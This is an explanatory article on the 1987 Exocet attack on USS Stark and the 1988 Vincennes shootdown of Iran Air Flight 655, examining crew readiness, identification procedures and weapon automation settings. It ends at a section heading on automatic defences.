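# USS Stark, USS Sides and the Vincennes shootdown: crew posture and automation in fast engagements

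## What were the Stark, the Vincennes and the Sides, and what did their crews control?

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the central Persian Gulf. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). The crew had followed the aircraft on radar for several minutes, but the formal investigation under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, since released by the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the ship never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

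On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging gunfire with Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it launched two missiles at an aircraft its crew had identified as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the time from first radar detection to impact as seven minutes and eight seconds.

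A third ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes on 3 July, and its crew followed the same airliner on their own radar. Their captain correctly judged it no threat. The Vincennes' crew mistakenly fired at it, while the Stark's crew had held fire against a real attack and lost 37 people. The quality of the equipment does not explain these different outcomes, because the Stark and the Sides were frigates of the same class and the Vincennes carried the most advanced air-defence equipment in the fleet.

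### The Gulf in 1987 and 1988

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By 1987 the land war looked like a stalemate that Iraq could lose but no longer win, according to *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987), a staff report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The report also explains why the fighting had spread to merchant shipping. Iraq exported all its oil by pipeline, while Iran exported virtually all of its oil by sea. Attacks on tankers therefore hurt Iran, which had no Iraqi tankers to hit in return. Instead, it attacked ships trading with Kuwait, which was giving Iraq money and the use of its ports and airspace. Of the 35 vessels that Iran is known to have attacked in the first two years of this "tanker war", 26 were sailing to or from Kuwaiti ports.

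The United States had kept a few warships in the Gulf since the late 1940s. In the spring of 1987 it agreed to put American flags on 11 Kuwaiti tankers and escort them. The committee's staff thought Washington wanted to repair American credibility after the disclosure of secret arms sales to Iran and to head off a Soviet offer to protect the same ships. The first escorted tankers sailed in July, two months after the attack on the Stark. In May the Stark had the more routine task of holding a radar picket station, a patrol area from which a ship watches air and sea traffic and reports what it finds.

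American crews had little reason to fear a deliberate Iraqi attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, published a year after the Stark was hit, described Iraq as "practically an ally". In the nine months before the attack, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 anti-shipping missions and struck 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Controllers aboard American radar planes patrolling the region labelled these flights "strike support general" rather than "hostile". But the Navy did fear a mistake, and before the Stark entered the Gulf, a briefing officer told its officers that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Iran had closed an exclusion zone to foreign vessels, and Iraq treated any ship inside it as hostile, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, so the safety of a warship near the edge of the zone depended on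 an Iraqi pilot's navigation. The Stark was outside the zone, by 10 to 15 nautical miles according to the Pentagon and by 20 according to Sharp's team.

By July 1988 the United States and Iran had been clashing for about a year. Iranian mines damaged the escorted tanker Bridgeton in July 1987 and the frigate Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988. The US Navy answered the second mining by attacking Iranian oil platforms, and sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat in the battle that followed. Iranian F-4 fighters flew from Bandar Abbas that day, and one kept closing on an American cruiser until the cruiser fired at it. Iran later moved F-14s to the same airfield, which airliners also used.

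Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, according to U.S. Department of Defense investigators. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The count reflects which aircraft the crews chose to challenge, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one July week. Even so, a sailor with a month in the Gulf would have learned to expect that a contact worth challenging was nearly always military.

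### Who sits in the combat information center

Officers steer a warship from the bridge, but the crew fights from the combat information center (CIC), a darkened room where operators at consoles gather the ship's sensor data and direct its weapons. On the Stark, the tactical action officer (TAO) was in charge of the CIC and could order the use of weapons when the captain was absent. A weapons control officer assigned missiles and guns to targets. Enlisted specialists tracked aircraft and surface ships, listened for foreign radars, and ran the fire-control radar and the close-in gun. On the night of the attack, one ensign was both weapons control officer and CIC watch officer.

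The Gulf rules of engagement, which set out when a ship could warn, threaten and fire, gave each commander "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to protect the ship. Commanders needed no permission from above to act in self-defence. The Stark's captain had designated his TAO in writing. He had also authorised his executive officer, the second in command, to direct the TAO in an emergency and relieve him if necessary. Three people aboard could therefore have ordered the Stark to shoot, and two of them were in the CIC when the first missile struck.

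The Vincennes had a larger team and divided the work among more people. A TAO handled the battle against the boats, while a second senior officer, known by the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", ran air defence for both the group of ships and the Vincennes itself, and advised the captain on it. The ship also had an anti-air warfare coordinator, but the captain had reorganised the watch for Gulf service. Fogarty's team found that this change removed the officer's coordinating role and left him largely a console operator. The air-defence team also included an identification supervisor, a tactical information coordinator and a missile system supervisor. Most of the team talked over one or two crowded headset circuits.

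Captain William Rogers sat in the room and practised command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless the commander objects. This lets a captain concentrate on one fight while others run the second, but he tends to receive their conclusions rather than the data behind them. Rogers usually did not read the small data display at his own position. He relied on operators who, he testified, were better trained to read it.

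The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was aboard a flagship in Bahrain. Rogers told him that he meant to engage the approaching aircraft, and Less agreed on condition that the Vincennes warn it first. Less had no usable real-time data link to the ships, so he could not check the voice reports from Rogers's officers.

### From a radar contact to a missile

The Stark's long-range air-search radar measured an aircraft's distance and direction but not its height. The Vincennes's SPY-1 radar also measured height, and it detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off. An aircraft detected at that distance and approaching at 360 knots would be overhead in less than eight minutes.

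The ship's computer then gives the contact a track number. Ships and radar planes exchanged these tracks over Link 11, a radio data link between their computers, so a crew could follow an aircraft that its own radar had not yet found. The Iraqi Mirage was track 2202 on every American screen in the area before the Stark's radar picked it up. A track number could also change. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the number became 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

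Operators next work out the closest point of approach (CPA), the nearest distance at which the contact will pass if it keeps its course and speed. For an aircraft much faster than the ship, the CPA is about R × sin θ, where R is the aircraft's range and θ is the angle between its heading and the direct line to the ship. At 40 miles, a heading five degrees off the direct line gives a CPA of roughly three and a half miles, and a five-degree turn toward the ship brings it to zero. A small turn can therefore erase a reassuring CPA at long range. The CPA also differs from ship to ship, so an aircraft heading straight for the Vincennes could pass well clear of the Sides, 18 miles away.

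Identification friend or foe (IFF) gives a crew its first evidence of what an aircraft is. The ship transmits a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers in one or more "modes". Mode II is military, but civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, so a Mode III reply does not distinguish them. Iranian military aircraft had answered in Modes I, II and III at various times, and the F-4s of April 1988 had not answered at all. The Vincennes received IFF replies in two ways. The Aegis system queried aircraft automatically and tied each answer to a track. An operator could also query through a separate console, the remote control indicator, which accepted replies only from a range of distances that he set by hand. That range did not move with the aircraft he had selected, so if he left it in place, he could receive another aircraft's reply and attribute it to the selected one.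 This is the investigators' best explanation for why one operator attributed a military code to the airliner.

Electronic support measures (ESM) are receivers that detect another craft's radar emissions and match them against a library of known types. The Stark, the Vincennes and the Sides all carried the same model, the SLQ-32. A match can be strong evidence of an aircraft's type, because few aircraft carry a Mirage's radar. The lack of a detection is harder to interpret, because an F-14 pilot can fly with the radar off, and none of the American ships detected the Airbus's weather radar that morning, although the SLQ-32 could recognise it.

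If doubt remains, the crew calls the aircraft by radio. American ships used two emergency frequencies, one military (243.0 MHz) and one international (121.5 MHz). The orders in force in 1987 told crews to ask for the aircraft's identity and intentions, repeat the question, and then warn the aircraft off if it kept approaching or gave an unsatisfactory answer. An airline pilot talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies may not hear these calls, and the ship's crew cannot tell whether a silent pilot has missed them or is ignoring them.

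A stronger step is fire-control illumination, in which the crew points a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. Military pilots carry receivers that detect the beam, so a pilot who means no harm has good reason to turn away. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short official history, explains that the captain of the Sides illuminated Flight 655 to provoke a reaction, but there was none. Airliners do not normally carry such receivers, so a lack of reaction is consistent with an airliner, but also with an attacker who has decided to continue.

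Firing a missile from the Vincennes took several human actions. The anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order to take the target. The missile system supervisor asked him to repeat it and then pressed a button marked "firing authorize". Rogers turned a firing key. On the Stark, an operator first had to lock a fire-control radar on to the target. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Stark's Standard missiles could have been used only against the Mirage, not against the Exocets once they were in flight.

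### What the cruiser had that the frigates lacked

The Vincennes was built around Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and missiles that could track many aircraft at once at long range and pass the tracks to other ships automatically. Cox calls it by far the most sophisticated system of its kind in the world at the time, and notes that no Aegis ship of the newest type had worked in the confined waters of the Gulf before. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings that Aegis did not identify aircraft types and that identification remained a matter for human judgment. Operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by its radar return.

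On the Vincennes, the captain and his senior officers faced four 42-inch-square screens that showed every track with its course, speed and any label an operator had attached. The screens could not show changes in altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to select it and read the figures from a small display on his own console.

Aegis also left far better evidence. Its tapes recorded, second by second, each track's position and the buttons most console operators pressed, but not the console actions of the captain, the TAO or Golf Whiskey. Investigators could therefore check people's memories against the system's data. Nothing similar exists for the frigates. Sharp's team pieced together events on the Stark from testimony and radio traffic recorded aboard another ship, and in places moved the recorded times by a minute to make the sources agree, so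 times for the Stark are good to about a minute. No data tapes from the Sides were available, so accounts of what its crew concluded rest on their own testimony.

### Which weapons could fire by themselves

The frigates carried Standard missiles, a 76 mm gun, machine guns, launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that decoy a missile's radar) and one Phalanx. The Vincennes had newer Standard missiles, two 5-inch guns and two Phalanx mounts. Phalanx, or the close-in weapon system (CIWS), is a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles in about the last mile of their flight. An Exocet covers that mile in five or six seconds, so the designers gave the gun a setting in which it fires without an order.

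The Phalanx mount has three relevant settings. In stand-by it has power but does not engage. In manual it searches for and tracks targets, but fires only when an operator gives the order. In automatic it searches, tracks and fires on its own at anything that fits its criteria, unless an operator has switched on a "hold fire" control.

| Weapon | Could it fire without a human order? |
|---|---|
| Standard missiles on the frigates | No |
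| Standard missiles on the Vincennes | Only if the crew had programmed the system to allow it; on 3 July people gave the orders |
| Deck guns and machine guns | No |
| Chaff launchers on the Stark | No; a sailor also had to go out on deck and arm them |
| Phalanx in stand-by or manual | No |
| Phalanx in automatic | Yes, unless "hold fire" was on |

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that his crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Many such aircraft flew over the Gulf. Sharp's team found that the gun was in stand-by, not manual, throughout the attack.

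A ship's weapon settings are tied to its overall readiness. Thompson's *Frigate's weapons turned off?*, a newspaper report from the week of the attack, gives the Navy's readiness scale as a spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Walter Urban, explained it. Condition 5 means the ship is in port, and Condition 4 is normal peacetime steaming. Condition 3 is a heightened alert, with a third of the crew on watch at the weapons. Condition 2 is just short of full battle readiness. In Condition 1, or general quarters, everyone is at battle stations.

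The Stark was in Condition 3. The Vincennes went to general quarters about half an hour before Flight 655 took off. Crews added a colour to the readiness condition to show the expected threat, white for the lower level and yellow for the higher. The Stark's captain believed the ship was at yellow, but his tactical action officer (TAO) believed it was at white.

A ship's condition number did not show whether a given weapon was ready. Urban said that a ship in Condition 3 would typically not have its weapons "energised", meaning powered and primed. The U.S. Naval Institute took the same condition to mean that crews could bring all weapons into action rapidly. By Urban's figures, a Phalanx mount could fire within five seconds if it was energised but would need five to six minutes if it was off. A fighter at 360 knots covers 30 to 36 nautical miles in five to six minutes.

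### Posture and two kinds of supervision

Posture here means a ship's readiness before an engagement: which stations are manned, how the weapons are set, what the orders say and what the crew expects. For example, three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, and while they waited they turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launchers. The Mirage never turned toward the ship and the crew fired nothing, but if it had attacked, they would already have finished most of the slow steps.

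Automation is a separate matter and refers to which steps a machine carries out without a person. The usual distinction for weapons is between human-in-the-loop control, in which the weapon cannot fire until someone orders it to, and human-on-the-loop supervision, in which the machine may engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Vincennes's missiles on 3 July were under human-in-the-loop control because they needed the captain's key. A Phalanx in automatic, with an operator ready to switch on "hold fire", is an example of human-on-the-loop supervision.

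Engineers give a gun an automatic setting, and a captain's orders and expectations determine whether anyone selects it. On 17 May 1987 the Stark's only Phalanx was in stand-by. On 3 July 1988 one of the Vincennes's two mounts was out of order and the other was in automatic with "hold fire" on. Neither ship's gun would have fired without a further human act, and people ordered the launch of the missiles that destroyed the airliner.

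## Why did the Stark never fire?

The Stark's crew never got as far as deciding whether to fire. For an hour they knew that an Iraqi military aircraft was flying down the Gulf towards them, and for the last ten minutes they had it on their own radar. But the TAO, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, did not see that it had turned towards the ship until about 2107, the minute its pilot launched the first missile. The crew were still filling seats and switching on equipment when the missile hit two minutes later.

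The main evidence is Rear Admiral Sharp's investigation, which his team finished within four weeks of the attack. In the version the Department of the Navy (2018) released, censors blacked out many passages, including almost all of the team's opinions. The U.S. Naval Institute's account fills some of the gaps.

### An hour's warning

At about 2000 local time, the crew of an American E-3 AWACS (airborne warning and control system) radar plane warned the Stark that an Iraqi Mirage was approaching, about 200 nautical miles away. Ten minutes later, the Stark's crew asked the radar plane to confirm that the track was an Iraqi military aircraft. Captain Brindel stopped in the CIC at about 2015, told Moncrief to keep a close eye on the aircraft, and reminded him that Iraqi flights had recently been going further south.

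Meanwhile the crew of the destroyer Coontz were reporting, on a voice circuit that the Stark's CIC monitored, that the aircraft was flying a "ship attack profile". The Navy used this name for the usual pattern of an Iraqi raid on shipping, which *No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018) describes. The pilot flew south along the edge of Kuwaiti and Saudi airspace, away from Iranian radar, to a preselected turning point. There he switched on his radar, turned east towards Iran, descended, sped up and fired an Exocet at any large echo inside the exclusion zone. He was supposed to identify the target first, but few pilots did. To the crew of a ship east of this route, an attacker would look like a passing aircraft until it turned.

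The officers on the bridge were occupied with a full-power run, an engineering test at top speed, which began at 2024. Brindel joined them at 2031. By about 2045 he knew that the Mirage was some 120 miles to the north-west and coming towards the ship. At 2055 he asked why the Coontz was reporting the aircraft when the Stark's own CIC did not have it on radar. The bridge passed the question down, and a petty officer reached over the air-tracking operator's shoulder and switched the long-range radar to its 80-mile setting. The Mirage appeared at 70 miles at 2058.

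Brindel had left the bridge for his cabin a minute or so earlier, after hearing that the power run had been short and not entirely successful. Nobody told him that the CIC had found the aircraft he had asked about.

### From contact to impact

Sharp's team established the times below. The ranges come from them, Cox and the Naval Institute.

| Time | The Mirage | Aboard the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 2058 | 70 miles away | Radar contact |
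| 2101–2102 | Still closing | A petty officer labels the track "air unknown" and tells Moncrief it will pass 4 miles away |
| 2103 | 43 miles away | The petty officer asks to send a radio warning; Moncrief says "No, wait" |
| 2105 | 32.5 miles away; turns towards the ship | Nobody notices the turn |
| 2107 | About 22 miles away; launches the first missile | Moncrief sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders a radio warning |
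| 2108 | About 15 miles away; launches the second missile | Two radio calls; a sailor goes on deck to arm the chaff launchers |
| 2109 | About 10 miles away | A fire-control radar locks on; the missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

At 2101 the petty officer who had labelled the track handed it to a more junior sailor and prepared to record details for a Marine-Air Report, which ships had to send to the flagship whenever they warned an unidentified aircraft. The watch was therefore expecting to warn the aircraft and then fill in the form.

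Accounts differ on whether Moncrief could have known of a radar lock-on when he said "No, wait". The U.S. Naval Institute has the Stark's receivers detecting the Mirage's radar at 2102 and the radar locking on to the ship for several seconds. Rear Admiral David Rogers led a separate inquiry with Iraqi officials in Baghdad. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* reports his team's finding that the crew first noticed the radar when the aircraft was 27 miles away, and took it to be searching. (The Rogers team's times are an hour ahead of Sharp's, probably because it used a different time zone.) If the Naval Institute is right, Moncrief held back the warning about a minute after a lock-on. In the Rogers version, the radar had not yet locked on. The Stark's last radio message before the impact was that the aircraft had locked on to the ship twice. This fits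 the Naval Institute's account better, since the Rogers team listed only one lock-on, but it does not settle when the first one happened.

The petty officer was asking only for a radio call, the first step in the orders then in force. The officer who briefed the Stark in February had said that ships were obliged to tell unknown aircraft who and where they were. Sharp's team recorded one refusal. A congressman investigating the attack said that Moncrief had twice dismissed the suggestion, according to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), which reprints newspaper stories from the period.

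The flagship was following the same track, and at about 2104 its staff asked the Stark by radio whether it was receiving the details. The Stark's CIC answered that it had the aircraft on radar and had identified it as an Iraqi F-1. The crew therefore knew that the aircraft was of a type that could carry Exocets a minute before it turned toward the ship.

Three other things were happening in the CIC at about this time. The sailor tracking surface ships twice reported a vessel that would pass within 1,000 yards, which the crew later judged a false contact. A technician sent a seaman to look for a missing operator. The executive officer came in to talk to Moncrief about ship's administration, saw that he was busy, and waited.

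After the Mirage turned at 2105, its bearing from the ship hardly changed while the range fell, which is how an object on a collision course appears on radar. A sailor was tracking it continuously on the long-range radar, but nobody in the CIC recognized this pattern for about two minutes.

The lookout saw the first launch at 2107 as a bright light on the horizon, and whoever took his report thought the light was a surface contact. In the same minute Moncrief noticed the turn and told the ensign who was doubling as weapons control officer to call the captain. Nobody answered in Brindel's cabin, and he was not on the bridge. (Sharp's team found that Brindel was in the cabin throughout, and an officer saw him come out of it just after the first impact, although Brindel told reporters three days after the attack that he had been in the command centre.) Moncrief then sent the ensign to the weapons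 console, where the ensign had to ask the executive officer to get up from the seat.

The Stark made two radio calls at 2108 on the military distress frequency, but did not use the wording its orders prescribed. The prescribed message gave the aircraft's own course and speed, so that a pilot could recognise that the ship meant him. The Stark's operator addressed an "unknown aircraft" and gave a bearing and a distance of 12 miles. If Cox is right that the second missile left the aircraft at 15.5 miles, both missiles were already in the air when the first call began. Exocets steer by their own radar, so a pilot who heard the call could not have recalled them. The Iraqi pilot's superiors told the Rogers team that he understood English, was monitoring the radio and heard nothing.

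Brindel's early account reversed the order of events, with the crew giving fair warning before the attack. He told the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that two or three minutes had passed between the second warning and the lookout seeing a missile. The recorded radio traffic does not support this. The launch ranges do fit the Pentagon's timings. An Exocet flies at about 600 miles an hour, so a missile launched from 22.5 nautical miles takes a little over two and a half minutes to arrive, and one launched 70 seconds later from 15.5 nautical miles takes under two. They should arrive about 20 to 25 seconds apart, and the Rogers team put the gap at 25.

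At about 2109 the lookout called "missile inbound" over the ship's sound-powered telephones. The message reached the bridge and a sailor on the telephone circuit in the CIC, but the sailor did not pass it to Moncrief. The fire-control technician asked to lock his radar on to the aircraft. Moncrief said "Fine", and the executive officer agreed and added "Let him know who we are". Both men were still treating the lock-on as a signal to a careless pilot. By the Rogers team's timing, the lock-on came about five seconds before the first missile hit. Neither the executive officer, Moncrief nor the ensign at the weapons console ever ordered a weapon assigned to the Mirage.

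### A pass at 11 miles or at 4

Sharp's team gave two figures for how close the crew expected the aircraft to come. In their summary, they wrote that Moncrief and others assumed it would fly by "no closer than 11 nautical miles". According to their detailed findings, the petty officer told Moncrief at about 2102 that it would pass at 4 nautical miles. The released version does not reconcile the two figures.

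The 11-mile and 4-mile predictions of how close the Mirage would pass may date from different minutes. The Mirage changed course and speed several times, and each change brought it nearer. At 2102 it was about 48 miles away, if it flew steadily between its recorded positions. From there, a heading about 13 degrees off the direct line to the ship would lead to an 11-mile pass, and a heading about 5 degrees off to a 4-mile pass, so an eight-degree turn would account for the difference. It remains unclear whether Moncrief noticed the 4-mile figure and thought it harmless, or still expected the wider pass.

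The more serious mistake was to rely on the closest point of approach (CPA) at all, because a pilot with an Exocet does not need to come close. Sharp's team put the missile's nominal range at 38 miles and noted that the crew knew the aircraft could fire it. The Mirage came within that distance at about 2104, when it still appeared to be passing by. Whether it passed at 11 miles or at 4, the ship would have been within range for several minutes.

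### Empty seats and switched-off aids

Some gaps in the ship's readiness made the attack harder to notice. The radar's automatic detector-tracker, which picks out contacts and follows them without an operator, was out of order, and the crew had not reported the fault up the chain of command. A sailor had to track the Mirage by hand. Sharp's team did not claim that the automatic tracker would have exposed the turn at 2105, but without it, someone had to be looking at the right track at the right moment to spot the turn.

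The Stark's SLQ-32 receivers could sound an alarm when they detected an incoming missile's radar, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had turned the sound off. He later said that too many things set it off and that it distracted him from analysing other signals. A detected missile would still have appeared as a symbol on the screen, but neither of the two operators saw one. The Naval Institute could not establish whether they missed it or the receivers never displayed it, because the Exocet data in the software may have been wrong or out of date. The alarm might therefore not have sounded even if it had been on.

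The weapons control officer's seat was also vacant when the attack began, because the ensign was covering two posts. The operator of the main fire-control radar and the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at about 2050. The senior technician on watch let him go, and neither Moncrief nor the ensign knew. At 2104 the technician sent a seaman to fetch him, but the operator was still away when the missile hit. A second fire-control radar worked but stayed in stand-by all evening.

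Nobody had armed the chaff launchers. A sailor asked permission to go on deck at about 2108 and armed them in about 45 seconds, too late for the crew to fire chaff. The Naval Institute adds that the heavy machine guns were unloaded and that the sailor assigned to them was lying down. The ship held a course of 300 degrees and never turned to bring more weapons to bear.

The Phalanx had also been failing one of its self-tests intermittently, a fault that investigators later traced to a wrongly connected wire. Brindel knew about the fault but did not report it, because a replacement part was on order and his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in "battle short", a mode that overrides its protective cut-outs. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, which was longer than the maintenance schedule allowed. They wrongly believed they could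 fire it for practice or calibration only in approved gunnery areas.

Some of these failings mattered more than others. Cox thinks the absent Phalanx operator made little difference, since the gun was not ready and the ship's own structure blocked its line of fire. The vacant weapons console delayed the crew by perhaps a minute at the end, which they would have avoided if someone had sat down at it when the Mirage first appeared. A crew that thought it might have to fight could have closed most of these gaps in the time available. Even the slow job of arming the chaff took less than a minute.

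### White or yellow

Like Moncrief, the ensign and the petty officer who asked to send the warning believed the Stark was at Condition III white, while Brindel thought it was at yellow. According to the Naval Institute, the ensign had therefore not set up his weapons console for yellow. When Moncrief sent him to it at 2107, he still had to start it up.

The disagreement also affects how one judges Brindel's actions that evening. He told his TAO to watch a particular aircraft, asked why it was not on radar, and then went to his cabin. If he believed his ship was at yellow, he had some reason to expect manned consoles and a call when the contact appeared. He got neither, and he had not checked. The executive officer, who was in the CIC for about five minutes before the impact, could have checked for him and had the authority to step in, but Sharp's team found that he did nothing to learn what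 was happening.

Cox puts the Stark at a lower state still, the peacetime Condition IV. Sharp's team has better evidence on this point, since the four people whose beliefs they recorded all said Condition III and differed only about the colour. But Cox's description fits how the watch behaved, and he adds that much of the crew was concentrating on an engineering inspection due the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’* quotes Brindel as saying that the crew's attention "had been less than what you would want" in those waters, though he denied that he and the executive officer were absorbed in the test. He pointed out that the Pacific Fleet did not let its ships run such tests in the Gulf, while the Atlantic Fleet, to which the Stark belonged, did.

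### What 330 missions had taught

A long run of harmless encounters had led the crew to expect no attack. None of the 330 Iraqi missions had hit an American warship, and Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987), published a week after the attack, argued that Iraqi and Iranian aircraft had locked their radars on to American ships many times and had always veered off when warned, so Brindel had no reason to expect anything else.

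But in that pattern the pilots turned away because they had been warned. The Stark's crew relied on the pattern but sent no warning until the first missile was on its way.

The 330 missions were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each mission had carried a risk of nearly 1 per cent to some American warship, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no attack in 330 missions. Most of the missions were probably irrelevant, because an Iraqi pilot could only hit an American ship by mistake if one was near his turning point. Iraqi pilots had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf, often without knowing what they were firing at, and American ships had escaped largely because they were seldom the nearest large radar echo. That protection weakened as the raids moved south towards the Stark's patrol station, but the number of past missions did not reflect the change.

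In February, Navy briefers warned the Stark's officers of indiscriminate attack and taught them how to recognise the ship attack profile. A message of 14 May reported an Iraqi raid in the central Gulf and forecast more over the next two weeks. Two days later, an intelligence advisory discussed the raids of 13 and 14 May and again warned that an indiscriminate attack was possible. On 16 May Brindel attended a briefing on those raids, and two more flights came south on the morning of the 17th. His reminder to Moncrief at 2015 shows that he had taken in some of this, but Sharp's team concluded that Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the possibility that the Mirage would attack.

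The warnings had so little effect, the Naval Institute argues, because the crew, new to the Gulf, picked up the outlook of the ships already there. Those crews trusted the radar planes to track everything in the air, and their commanders worried chiefly about mines and political embarrassment, such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet and disciplined the officers, accepted part of this. He wrote that the attack came from a source "considered not likely to act in a manner hostile" to an American ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

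Brindel blamed pressure from above for the Stark's failure to fire. In a July 1988 interview, which Time reprinted, he said that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims in about 1985, after a radar plane passed on false information. He said senior officials had drilled the episode into every commander in the Gulf and urged extreme restraint. Navy officials could not immediately confirm the incident.

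Restraint is a good explanation for why the crew held fire at 2105, when an aircraft was turning towards them and no missile was in sight. It is a much weaker explanation for what happened at 2103, when the petty officer wanted only to use the radio. Commanders who feared shooting down the wrong aircraft had good reason to want early radio calls, because a call tells the pilot who he is approaching and gives the ship a chance to learn who he is. The orders also called for graduated steps if nobody answered, and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

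Three days earlier, the Coontz's crew had faced the same kind of aircraft under the same orders, and they had called the pilot and readied their weapons. They had the same briefings and the same fear of an incident, so the command's caution cannot fully explain what happened on the Stark, and the habits of the Stark's watch matter more.

### Mirage or business jet

Sharp's team found that a single Mirage F-1 fired both missiles. This finding has long been disputed because, as Cox explains, the French had sold Iraq a version of the Mirage equipped to carry only one Exocet. The rival theory is that the aircraft was a Dassault Falcon 50, a business jet that had the Mirage's Cyrano IV radar and that the Iraqis used as a trainer.

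Cooper's *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* gives the fullest version of the claim that a modified Falcon business jet attacked the Stark. Iraqi intelligence officers had used a Falcon to photograph an Iranian oil terminal from an airline route, which gave the air force the idea that a business jet could also carry missiles. French engineers fitted another Falcon with the Mirage's radar and weapons system, and Iraq received it in February 1987. On its first combat flight, on 17 May, the crew followed the usual Mirage route, turned left and fired twice at a ship on the edge of the exclusion zone. Cooper says a veteran pilot, whom he does not name, flew the mission. He adds that the first Mirages built to carry two Exocets reached Iraq only later that year.

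Others have repeated the story, including The National Interest's *How a Modified Iraqi Falcon 50 Business Jet* (2019). Military.com's *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy* also wrongly attributes it to the Navy, saying that the board of inquiry ruled out a Mirage. Sharp's team named the Mirage as the attacker, after asking technical specialists whether an F-1 could carry two Exocets.

Cox was an intelligence briefer for the Navy's senior admiral at the time and remembers the debate. He thinks the Iraqis had modified a Mirage to carry two missiles and that this was the first attempt, which would explain why the pilot had trouble holding a steady altitude. The Falcon theory also accounts for the two missiles, but its main support is one unnamed pilot, and Cooper's account of the ship is unreliable. He says Brindel ordered a radio warning as the aircraft approached, but Brindel was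 in his cabin. Nobody outside Iraq has been able to question the pilot, because the Iraqis never made him available to the investigators. The evidence from the Stark isn't enough to identify the aircraft either, because the crew saw an echo and a Cyrano IV signal in the dark, and either aircraft would have produced both.

Which of the two aircraft it was matters little for explaining the crew's decisions. They thought they were watching an Iraqi aircraft that could carry Exocets, on a known attack route, and both candidates fit that description.

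### The Navy's inquiry and the House's

While Sharp's team held hearings in Bahrain, House Armed Services Committee staff spent about three days there on their own informal inquiry. Brindel, Moncrief, the executive officer and the ensign declined, on their lawyers' advice, to make statements to the staff. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, called the resulting 30-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) preliminary because it lacked their statements.

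The two inquiries agreed on most of the crew's failures, including the late warning and the failure to turn the ship, but differed over how widely to spread the blame. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that the House staff found errors by both the ship and the Iraqi pilot, who had not checked his target by eye or made a serious effort to monitor the emergency frequencies. Aspin added that such an incident was bound to happen, because Iraqi pilots were careless about identifying targets and American officials assumed they would leave American ships alone. The Navy blamed the ship. Sharp's team wrote of a "total collapse" of its fighting capabilities, and the Naval Institute quotes their view that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership".

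Sharp's team had better evidence about what happened inside the CIC, because they could question the officers who ran it, but they were less well placed to judge those officers' superiors. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote when he endorsed the findings that the focus was "correctly on STARK itself" and that the Navy was examining the chain of command separately. Brindel complained that the investigation had not gone "high enough". He and Aspin had a point about the assumption regarding Iraqi intentions, since Kelso, who reprimanded Brindel, described the same assumption as a mitigating factor. But the whole force shared that assumption, so it cannot explain why one ship's CIC was so much less prepared than another's.

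The inquiries' statements about whether the crew could have escaped damage are also compatible, although they seem to conflict. Sharp's team was writing about what the crew had permission to do, and held that the rules of engagement were sufficient for the Stark to defend herself "without absorbing the first hit". The House staff was writing about what the crew's weapons could be relied on to achieve, and concluded that "No action Stark could have taken would have foreclosed the possibility of a hit", although some would have made one less likely.

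## Would automatic defences have saved the Stark?

The House staff doubted that anything could have ruled out a hit, including the Phalanx, the only weapon aboard that could have fired at the Exocets without an order. In stand-by, the gun had no chance of stopping them. On automatic it would have had some chance, but the ship was pointing the wrong way for it, the crew had not fired it for eight weeks, and it would have had five or six seconds to deal with each missile.

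### A gun that needed no warning

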